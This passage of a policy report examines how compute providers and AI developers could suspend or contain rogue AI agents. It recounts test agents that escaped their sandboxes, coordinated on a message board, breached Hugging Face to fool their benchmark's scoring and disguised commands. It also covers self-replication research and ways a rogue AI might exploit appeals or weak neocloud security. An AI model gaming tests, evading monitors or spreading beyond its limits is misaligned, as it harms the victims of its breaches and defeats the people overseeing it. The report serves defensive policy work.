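On May 19, Google suspended one of its larger customers, as far as anyone outside the company can tell by the same automatic process that suspended many other accounts. So hyperscalers are not always too timid to act against big customers. But after an embarrassment like this, a provider will be tempted to exempt its largest accounts from automatic suspension. A rogue AI would benefit greatly from that, because large customers have plenty of computing power and so much traffic that an intruder's would hardly stand out, and many of them run AI agents of their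 own.

A provider could avoid much of this dilemma by suspending only part of an account. If it can identify and stop only the machine causing trouble, a mistake shuts down one of Railway's machines, so the provider can act on much weaker evidence. Google would have needed Railway's help to tell one tenant from another, but it could have stopped the suspicious machines and left the control system running.

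### Would a gentler suspension still stop a rogue AI?

Providers could make their mistakes less costly, but some of the ways to do it would give a rogue AI more time.

The software that runs a virtual machine can pause it and keep its memory and disk unchanged. A paused program can't compute or send anything, so pausing stops a rogue AI on that machine as completely as deletion would, while preserving the evidence. If the suspension was a mistake, the provider can resume the machine.

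An accident at Google in 2024 shows why it is worth preserving a suspended customer's disk. Google's operators left a setting blank when they set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian fund. This gave the cloud an expiry date, when Google's systems automatically deleted it. UniSuper would have lost everything it stored there if it had not kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Google had not suspended UniSuper, but a provider that deleted a suspended customer's data would do the same damage.

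Preserving disks doesn't prevent an outage. Railway recovered all of its disks and was still down for about eight hours. To undo a suspension quickly, a provider also has to preserve the network settings and the order in which machines start. Google Cloud warns customers that they may have to restart services by hand after a billing suspension. Providers could record what is running before they stop it, and practise restoring it. This wouldn't help a rogue AI, because it speeds up recovery only after the provider has decided to restore the account.

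**Blocking outgoing connections.** A firewall can stop a machine from opening connections while still letting it answer visitors. An online shop would stay up but couldn't contact its payment processor. If Google had done this to Railway, the edge proxies could probably have kept fetching their lists, provided the proxies opened those connections themselves.

A rogue AI on a blocked machine couldn't attack other computers, copy itself to them or open a tunnel to the outside, as ROME did. But the machine could still send data in its replies to visitors, so an accomplice or another copy of the AI could connect and download whatever it offered, including the model's weights. A full block like DigitalOcean's would prevent this, but it would also take the shop offline.

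The block also has to extend to the customer's keys. DigitalOcean advises the owner of a blocked machine to start a new one and move everything there. This is sensible for an honest customer, but a rogue AI that still had a working key somewhere else could do the same.

**Human review for large or long-standing customers** would probably have spared Railway, but of the remedies, it gives a rogue AI the most time. At Worldstream, a Dutch host, staff make all substantive decisions about complaints, and in 2025 they took a median of 48 hours to act (Worldstream, 2026). They took no action on 77% of the 1,525 complaints about attacks, scanning and malware. Among complaints of all kinds that led to no action, only 3% failed because the activity was allowed. Far more often, the machine wasn't Worldstream's or the complaint lacked information. These reviewers were careful, but the intruder who took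 over an AWS account in eight minutes would have finished long before they decided.

A fixed threshold would also be easy to exploit. Under the rule DigitalOcean considered, an AI could open an account and behave well for 90 days, or steal access to an older one. The provider can reduce the risk by restricting the account automatically while a person decides whether to suspend it. When AWS restricts a leaked key, it immediately opens a support case so that the customer has somewhere to reply. That restriction does not affect running machines, so a suspected rogue AI would call for a stronger first step. The provider could reasonably block the network and the creation of new machines, with a person on call to decide within minutes.

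Akamai lets customers contest many abuse reports before it restricts their network (Akamai, 2026). It forwards the report and sets a deadline, and if the customer doesn't answer, software can impose the restriction automatically. In the first half of 2025, Akamai took an average of five days to act on complaints. This arrangement suits disputes about content, but it would work badly against a rogue AI. An AI with access to the account's email could contest every report within seconds, while an honest shopkeeper might miss the deadline and go offline.

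A provider could staff an appeal line without slowing down its suspensions, because an appeal comes after the suspension. If Google had answered Ayer in an hour, no attacker would have gained any time. DigitalOcean could have saved Raisup about 40 hours by answering as quickly.

A rogue AI might use the appeals process to regain access. On its appeal form, Google asks for the cause of the problem, the steps taken to fix it, the billing number and other details. An AI that had taken over a company's account could fill in the form convincingly. After the November 2026 mistake, Google promised to let more people recover their accounts by text message. That would help against a thief who doesn't have the owner's phone, but an AI that had opened the account itself would have supplied the phone number. Calling a contact the provider already knows would be safer, though a new customer who signed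 up with only an email address may have to wait longer.

### Restoring access too soon

Staff who answer appeals quickly also need to know whether the danger has passed. Railway had to judge this in October 2026, when an intruder using AI agents broke into its systems. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) puts the first break-in at 07:28 UTC on October 20 and the alert at 13:58. At 17:03, Railway stopped its customers from building new versions of their programs. It replaced the stolen credential 25 minutes later and, believing it had contained the intruder, let building resume.

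However, the intruder had already copied Railway's code, which made it easier to find other weaknesses. Railway halted builds again at 07:22 the next morning and removed the intruder two hours later. It didn't restore builds for all customers until late on October 22. Railway's engineers knew their systems and were watching the intruder around the clock, and they still reopened too early. An employee at a cloud company who gets an urgent call from a customer like Railway knows much less about what is running in the account, and has to decide while millions of people are offline.

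## What happened when AI agents escaped in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent days in other companies' systems before anyone stopped them. They took over a customer's application on Modal, stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and broke into Hugging Face. Each of these companies could have cut the agents off from its own machines, and OpenAI could have shut them down altogether. Hugging Face acted first, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had caught its agents misbehaving two weeks before the break-in and had let the test continue.

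### The test and the message board

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking software, because it wanted to find the limit of their abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran for that purpose.

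Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

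Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR found a slightly different motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had worked out within hours how to produce the secret strings, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had got them. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

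The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), were:

| Company | Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Let the test continue |
| OpenAI | July 4–6 | Agents overload Artifactory, and staff find that they had taken control of it | Rebuilt Artifactory, then resumed testing on July 7 |
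| OpenAI | July 19 | The security tool sends a new alert | Began stopping the tests |
| OpenAI | July 20 | Evidence links the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| OpenAI | July 23 | Staff report that all workloads using the model family are off | Locked away the models' weights |
| OpenAI | July 29 | Staff find one more version of the model running | Shut it down |
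| Hugging Face | July 11 | Agents breach its production systems | No known response that day |
| Hugging Face | July 13 | Agents are copying source code | Cut off their access |
| Hugging Face | July 16 | The model behind the attack is still unknown | Disclosed the attack publicly |
| Modal | July 9–13 | Agents use a customer's open application as a launchpad | No known action |
| Organization 1 | July 9–13 | Agents use a user's account to store files | No known action |

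### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble as early as May. On May 26, agents in training reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and going online when it wasn't supposed to.

On June 27, a security tool reported port scanning inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

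OpenAI faced few of the difficulties that slow a compute provider. It was running the agents itself, so it did not have to interpret a contract or worry about a customer's lost sales. Suppose pausing the test would have cost $50,000 in delayed research, and runaway agents might do $5 million of damage (both figures are invented). By the same reasoning as for suspending an account, OpenAI should have paused the test if it saw more than about a 1% chance of that damage. Staff already knew the agents were doing something they shouldn't, but may have considered it harmless because all the scanning they had seen was inside the company.

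A week later the agents were so active that Artifactory stopped working. On July 5, staff found an administrator account that the agents had created and programs they had installed. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the weakness the agents had used. It brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, agents were on the internet again.

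OpenAI had repaired the software the agents broke into but had not dealt with the agents. According to its report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' messages were. Yet the staff who investigated the June alert had found a message board eight days earlier. If they had passed this on, the leaders might have treated the July outage as a problem with the models and kept the tests off for longer.

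METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the June decision relies on the company's word. There is little reason to doubt the account, because it is embarrassing to OpenAI.

OpenAI also had better evidence than any compute provider could normally get, because its models write out their reasoning as they work. One agent that found the message board wrote, "We've found other agents!" A provider watching network traffic would have seen only requests for software packages. But OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of models its own staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to models being tested. After the incident, it ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on a sample of the agents' work. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

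This kind of evidence may become less reliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its monitors.

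### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

On Saturday, July 11, at 04:38 UTC, an agent extracted some of the credentials of Hugging Face's production systems from those systems. By 16:07, agents were running commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator powers over several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

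Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts connected these signs and revealed the intrusion. But the system did not alert the on-call team, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

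Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday, July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first credentials leaked. Tech Trenches dates the containment to July 16, but that was the day Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion and said it had responded "earlier this week".

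The number of attempts made the attack hard to see. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most failed, and staff had to find the few that worked among thousands of minor events in several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

Hugging Face did not need to know who was responsible before cutting the agents off, because nobody had permission to do what they were doing. Three days later, it still did not know which model was behind them. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It reported the attack to law enforcement without having identified the model.

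By then there were also fewer agents. METR found that many of their runs had ended early on July 12, in two large batches, for reasons it could not determine. The way OpenAI had set up its tests may therefore have helped end the attack. But the remaining agents were still doing harm, copying Hugging Face's source code in the early hours of July 13. Without the cut-off, they could have continued until their runs ended.

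Hugging Face didn't know where the agents came from, which made its response harder. It couldn't tell pieces of benchmark code from real malware, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to the security training company SANS. It also couldn't ask OpenAI to turn the agents off. Hugging Face had protected its own systems, but OpenAI was still running similar tests, and six days later other agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

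### When safeguards block the victim

Hugging Face ran into a false positive of its own while investigating. It first tried to analyze the agents' logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

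The safeguards screened requests by their content, and an investigator's requests contain the same code as an attacker's. A compute provider that judges workloads by their conduct could also mistake an investigator for an attacker. If Hugging Face had rented a machine to study the attack, a memory scan might have found malicious programs and stolen credentials on it. Suspending the machine would have left Hugging Face without its evidence during an emergency. A provider could avoid this by letting customers register security investigations in advance, but it would have to check that the person registering was really the customer.

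### What Modal knew

Modal's customer had published an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. The application would compile and run anyone's code without requiring a login. As of late July, neither OpenAI nor Modal had named the customer (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*).

The agents began running commands in the application on July 9. OpenAI recorded the first command at 08:30 UTC, while Hugging Face, according to noze's summary, recorded commands with full administrator rights from 04:01. The agents used the application as a base for the rest of the attack, sending requests to other services, running attack tools and collecting what they had stolen.

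There seems to be no public record that Modal noticed the agents, received a warning or suspended anything during the incident. Modal said in a statement that the agents had not compromised its platform and had stayed inside the customer's container. It did not say when it found out, who told it, or what it did about the application. Modal's involvement became public on July 28, when its chief technology officer confirmed it to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters. OpenAI did not answer questions about Modal from Fortune (2026).

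Hugging Face or OpenAI might have warned Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while it was fighting the intrusion, so it knew about the machine by then and may have contacted Modal or the customer. OpenAI knew by late July that its agents had used four accounts on four services. Forlini reported that on July 28, a week after announcing that its models were responsible, OpenAI said it "would" notify the owners of those services directly. It is unclear whether it had already told any of them.

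Modal would have had difficulty spotting the agents on its own. They had no Modal account and were only using a customer's application. That application was built to run strangers' code, and much of that code was presumably attack code even on a normal day, because CyberGym tests hacking skill. The agents also passed data through temporary connections and public text-sharing websites, as legitimate programmers do. Late on July 12 they connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, which was more unusual, since a benchmark has no obvious reason to join another company's network. But Modal might have seen only an encrypted connection, and by then the agents had already been in Hugging Face's production systems for almost two days.

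A complaint to Modal would probably not have stopped the agents in time either. The agents extracted the first credentials from Hugging Face between 44 and 49 hours after taking over the launchpad, depending on whose records are right. Worldstream's staff took a median of 48 hours to act on complaints. At that pace, a provider would have cut off the launchpad at about the time the breach began, even if someone had complained in the first minute. Few people had a reason to complain before the agents harmed anyone.

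Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from logs that the agents had left in the sandbox. Modal would have erased much of that evidence if it had deleted the sandbox instead of stopping it.

### What Organization 1 knew

Organization 1 stores software files for its users. On July 9, agents found one user's login details in an archive of public posts, and within an hour they were uploading files to that user's account. They used the account until July 13 to store attack code, stolen credentials and data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that they had harmed Organization 1 beyond using this account.

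As with Modal, there seems to be no record of Organization 1 noticing or suspending the account, and OpenAI has not named the company. The files were still publicly available on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI, whose agents had put the files there, traced them while investigating its own systems and began a process to preserve copies and remove the originals. OpenAI did not state in its report whether Organization 1 helped.

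Organization 1 had even less reason for suspicion than Modal. The agents logged in with valid credentials and uploaded files to a file storage service. The company could have noticed a login from an unfamiliar address, but people change computers and travel, so this would have been weak evidence for suspending an account.

### Leaked credentials

Organization 1 could have looked for a much simpler sign, because its user's login details were already public. A search like the one that led AWS to restrict Hercz's key within 67 seconds might have found the leaked login before the agents did.

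Hugging Face had the same opportunity. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens, which act like keys, in a public dataset on the company's site and posted them on the message board for others to use. Hugging Face was well placed to find and cancel the tokens because it had issued them and was hosting the page where they appeared. Agents had already found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, and had used some to set up a relay on Hugging Face's machines through which they could reach other websites.

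Cancelling the tokens might not have prevented the attack, since the agents could have found other tokens or opened their own accounts. But Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens without having to recognise that an AI was involved.

### What a suspension would have achieved

The agents could have carried on without Modal or Organization 1. When someone blocked one of their channels, they switched to another, according to a passage from Hugging Face's timeline that skybrian reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They rebuilt their tools each time they started in a new sandbox. They sent instructions through text-sharing websites, datasets on Hugging Face, and more than a hundred disposable addresses on a public service for testing web requests. If Modal had suspended its customer on July 9, the agents would have had to look for another open machine.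 This would have delayed them, perhaps by a lot, but probably would not have ended the attack.

The message board made the agents harder to stop one by one. They shared credentials and techniques on it, so when one agent lost its access, the others could still use what it had found. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents then passed on parts of their work. Stopping the coordinator would have caused some confusion, but the other agents would still have had the instructions.

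All the agents depended on models that OpenAI was running. Stopping those models would have stopped every agent at once, including the ones working through Modal. A suspension by Modal would have taken away only one of their tools.

Another compute provider, the public cloud company that hosted part of OpenAI's research environment, may have been able to do more. OpenAI's report doesn't name the company or mention any warning from it. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to request load balancers, which direct traffic from the internet to a customer's machines. These requests would have looked to the provider like they came from OpenAI, which often makes large changes to its systems. The provider would have needed strong evidence to suspend a leading AI developer's account, and OpenAI itself did not yet have that evidence.

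### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the public announcement, to ask as a customer whether the attack on Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this conversation to July 16. Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI had developed the attacker.

On Sunday, July 19, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity in Artifactory. A different internal model was running in a separate test, and its agents had found a secret key and some code left behind by the earlier agents. They used these to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime the agents got much further:

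| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool sends an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the task it was originally given |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

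OpenAI dates its first containment measures to July 20, when it blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the research environment's network access. But according to its own list of events, staff stopped tests on July 19.

OpenAI also learned then what its agents had done. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from Organization 1 and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder in its systems had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account. Neither company had been able to identify the source from its own records, but they did so together within a day.

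A week had passed since Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The delay affected what OpenAI did next, though not Hugging Face's decision to cut them off. If the companies had compared their evidence on July 13, OpenAI could have stopped its tests six days earlier and probably prevented the attack on its own systems. Hugging Face might not have had the Artifactory address by then, or have known what it meant. Still, a victim that finds an AI agent in its systems could immediately send the agent's network addresses and account names to the main AI developers. This would take little effort, and a developer could check its logs without the victim having to accuse anyone.

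### Ten days to find every copy

OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the models had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible for the attack and had locked away the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it. On July 29, it found another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic, and shut that down too.

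OpenAI therefore needed ten days from the first stop to find the last known version, even though it controlled the environment and knew which models it was looking for. Nothing in its report suggests that the last version had attacked anyone, and staff might have found it sooner if it had done so. A compute provider would have more difficulty finding copies of someone else's model.

Stopping an agent also leaves its files behind. The agents of July 19 could become administrators without finding a new method because earlier agents had left the key where they could read it. After a suspension, a provider should look for keys, accounts and programs that an AI has left in other systems, and disable them before restoring access. Otherwise, an agent that looks harmless could use them to continue what the last one was doing.

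### Pausing when in doubt

OpenAI has since changed how its staff are supposed to respond to alerts. Software now checks the reasoning and actions of models in training and testing, and OpenAI is extending it to every workload in which a model uses tools. The most serious alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

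Under the new rule, the June test would have paused unless someone showed that nothing was wrong. Instead, it continued because nobody was persuaded that it had to stop. If staff had applied the rule on July 19, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is easier to make now than it would have been in July, because OpenAI knows what to look for. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI had an alert in June, investigated it correctly and did not pause. The duty to pause is therefore more important than the extra monitoring.

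Compute providers could adopt the same rule for mild restrictions, but not easily for full suspensions, because a mistaken suspension could cause another outage like Railway's. OpenAI loses only some research time when it pauses a test by mistake.

A developer can reasonably pause on much weaker evidence, but a pause delays work its staff want to finish, and outsiders probably won't know if staff ignore an alert. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's planned changes, so for now outsiders have to trust that OpenAI's staff will follow the rule when an important test is behind schedule.

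## Would a rogue AI be within a provider's reach?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on models running at OpenAI, so one company could have stopped them all. A rogue AI that had its own copy of a model on somebody else's machines would not depend on a single company in this way. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, which AI systems have already done, from full escape, which is still hypothetical. After a full escape, a compute provider's power over the AI would depend on whose machines the AI was using.

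### Five places a rogue AI could run

| Where the AI runs | Who can turn it off | What they might notice | What a suspension would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's own cluster | The developer, and the landlord if the developer rents the machines | The AI's written reasoning, its commands, odd data transfers | Stops every agent that depends on a model there |
| A hijacked customer account | The provider or the customer | A higher bill, unfamiliar keys and machines | Stops the copies in that account, and perhaps the customer's business |
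| An account under a false or borrowed identity | The provider | False details, a stolen card, attacks on outsiders | Stops the copies until the AI opens another account |
| A host that ignores complaints or asks for no identity | The host, or the companies that supply it | The same traffic as any other provider, if it looks | Nothing if the host refuses to act, otherwise a short interruption |
| Privately held hardware | The owner | Perhaps a slow device | Nothing, because there is no account to suspend |

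The developer is best placed to stop its own AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was in a similar position in July 2026 with agents it was running itself. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to the institute's own incident report. The institute could act that quickly because it was running the agents, but the hour doesn't include the time they had been active before anyone noticed.

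If the developer rents its cluster, the cloud provider can also shut it down but sees much less of what runs on it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the leading AI developers rent whole physical machines and generally give the neocloud's staff at most read access. The provider would therefore probably suspend such a customer only if the customer asked.

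If a rogue AI hijacks a customer's account, both the provider and the customer want it gone, and the customer will eventually see the extra charges on its bill. How soon it notices them depends on its size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly small open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Twenty copies would add $480 to $960 a day. A small business such as a bakery would notice that on its next bill, but Railway, which was paying Google about $2 million a month, would have seen its bill rise by only about 1%.

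If an AI rents an account under a false identity, there is no victim to complain about the bill, but the AI has to pay it. One copy of that small model would cost about $700 to $1,400 a month, so the AI would need an income or a supply of stolen cards. Stolen cards make the account easier to catch, because their real owners report them. The account is harder to catch if a real person rents it for the AI, knowingly or not, because the name and card are genuine and the provider can judge only by the activity on the machines.

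A host that doesn't ask customers to identify themselves may still answer abuse reports promptly. It can then stop a rogue AI as well as AWS can, but it can't recognise the AI when it signs up again. AWS also asks new customers for little identifying information, because the bank that issued the customer's card has done most of the checking. If a host takes cryptocurrency and asks for no documents, nobody has checked the customer's identity.

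A bulletproof host has the switch and won't use it, so the victims depend on its suppliers or the police.

No cloud provider can suspend a model that runs on private hardware. Someone with a few GPUs at home can download an open-weight model, and such models are not far behind the best. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An internet service provider could cut off the building's connection, which would protect outsiders but leave the model running. If the model ran on thousands of household devices without their owners' knowledge, someone would have to deal with each household.

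### What the tests showed up to 2025

A rogue AI can reach most of these places only if it can copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights, the program that turns the model into an agent, and the software to run both.

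In a 2024 analysis, METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat, which it called rogue replication. No model at the time could complete every step of the process.

In 2025, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested five leading models on four abilities its researchers thought an AI would need to replicate itself: getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. According to the paper's abstract, the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

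The models were good at navigating a compute provider's website, starting a machine of the right size and handling cryptocurrency. But they failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. So in 2025 these models would not have got past a provider that checked documents, but they might have got past one that took cryptocurrency without checks.

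That barrier has probably weakened. The institute expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially as models got better at generating images. In August 2026 the institute reported that an agent in its hacking tests had fabricated identities, according to CybersecAsia's *As more AI agents go rogue* (2026). But the agent was trying to fool a software project's maintainer, which is easier than fooling a company that checks documents.

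*RepliBench* tests the steps of self-replication separately. A model that can't do them all probably can't replicate, and even one that can might fail to combine them. Air and colleagues report that scores on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the improvements appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. In *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark run in a controlled setting, eight models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

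### Copies that make copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research published a test of the whole process. They gave an agent one prompt and a server to attack. The agent had to find the server's weakness, break in, copy a model and its software onto the server, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the new copy answered questions.

| Model in control | Released | Model it copied | Success rate |
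|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | Itself | 33% |

The rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time and Claude Opus 4.6 a tenth of the time. The 81% refers to Claude installing Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Claude did not copy itself because its own weights are on Anthropic's systems, and the agent had no access to them. To escape, a Claude model would first have to steal its own weights.

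The researchers also let the model keep copying itself from one machine to the next. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three small cloud companies, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second, copied itself there and gave the copy its prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. By the end, all three companies would have had to act to stop it. By comparison, Worldstream typically takes two days to act on a complaint.

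But the researchers had made the task easy. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agent didn't have to work out which server to attack. It also needed servers with powerful GPUs, which few internet-facing machines have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description, but compute providers still have reason to worry, because ordinary worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, have done a great deal of damage without a planner.

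AI models might soon be able to run without a powerful GPU. In a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026) tested whether AI could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A small model, with 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, but the researchers had removed some of the security steps from those tests (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

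Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. A population of copies of such a model might take days to double, and it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. The copies would be much less capable than a leading model, but no compute provider could reach them.

None of this shows that an AI would try to spread without being told to. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But in another experiment that Air and colleagues describe, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. Criminals, who already release worms, could also prompt an open-weight model to spread, as the researchers did.

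Some agents could spread without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model elsewhere. Copying the text files is much easier than copying a model's weights, but the agents still depend on whoever runs the model. If they all used one company's model, and that company could tell their requests from those of ordinary users, it could stop them all by refusing those requests, with little need for the compute providers hosting the text files to act.

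### Sutskever's warning about neoclouds

In 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He predicted that the next group of rogue agents would try to seize a neocloud's machines and use them to multiply. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially and urged companies with strong security models to help them, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*.

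The prediction fits what a rogue AI would need, because most servers on the internet have no suitable GPU, while a neocloud has thousands in one place. The industry is also attracting newcomers. The investor Sarah Guo has observed that AI start-ups of many kinds are turning into neoclouds.

Nanos and colleagues provide evidence that providers' security is often weak. Between April and July 2026 they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers and repeatedly found poor separation between customers. Sometimes they could see information about other customers, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At one provider, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run programs on another's machines. They used only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old, which an AI agent could also read about.

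An intruder that moves between tenants would be worse for a provider than one that stays within a single customer's account, which the provider can suspend. It may be running on machines that, according to the provider's records, belong to several innocent customers or to nobody. Nanos and colleagues noticed many idle GPUs on one provider's monitoring page, and a model running on an idle GPU would add nothing to any customer's bill. If the intruder also controlled the systems that start and stop machines, the provider might have to unplug the machines by hand.

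No neocloud seems to have publicly answered Sutskever, but the providers that Nanos and colleagues tested fixed the problems, or confirmed in writing that they were doing so, within the 90 days the testers allowed. When some were slow or confrontational, the testers told those providers' customers and investors. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence, which seems like the help Sutskever wanted. Nanos and colleagues dismissed the letter as clichés.

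Sutskever's scenario is still a forecast, and nobody has reported a rogue AI taking over a neocloud. The July agents did not need to, because OpenAI was already supplying their computing power. An AI with a different goal might well look for GPUs, but it might find it easier to steal a careless customer's key at a hyperscaler than to take over a neocloud.

### Splitting one job among several providers

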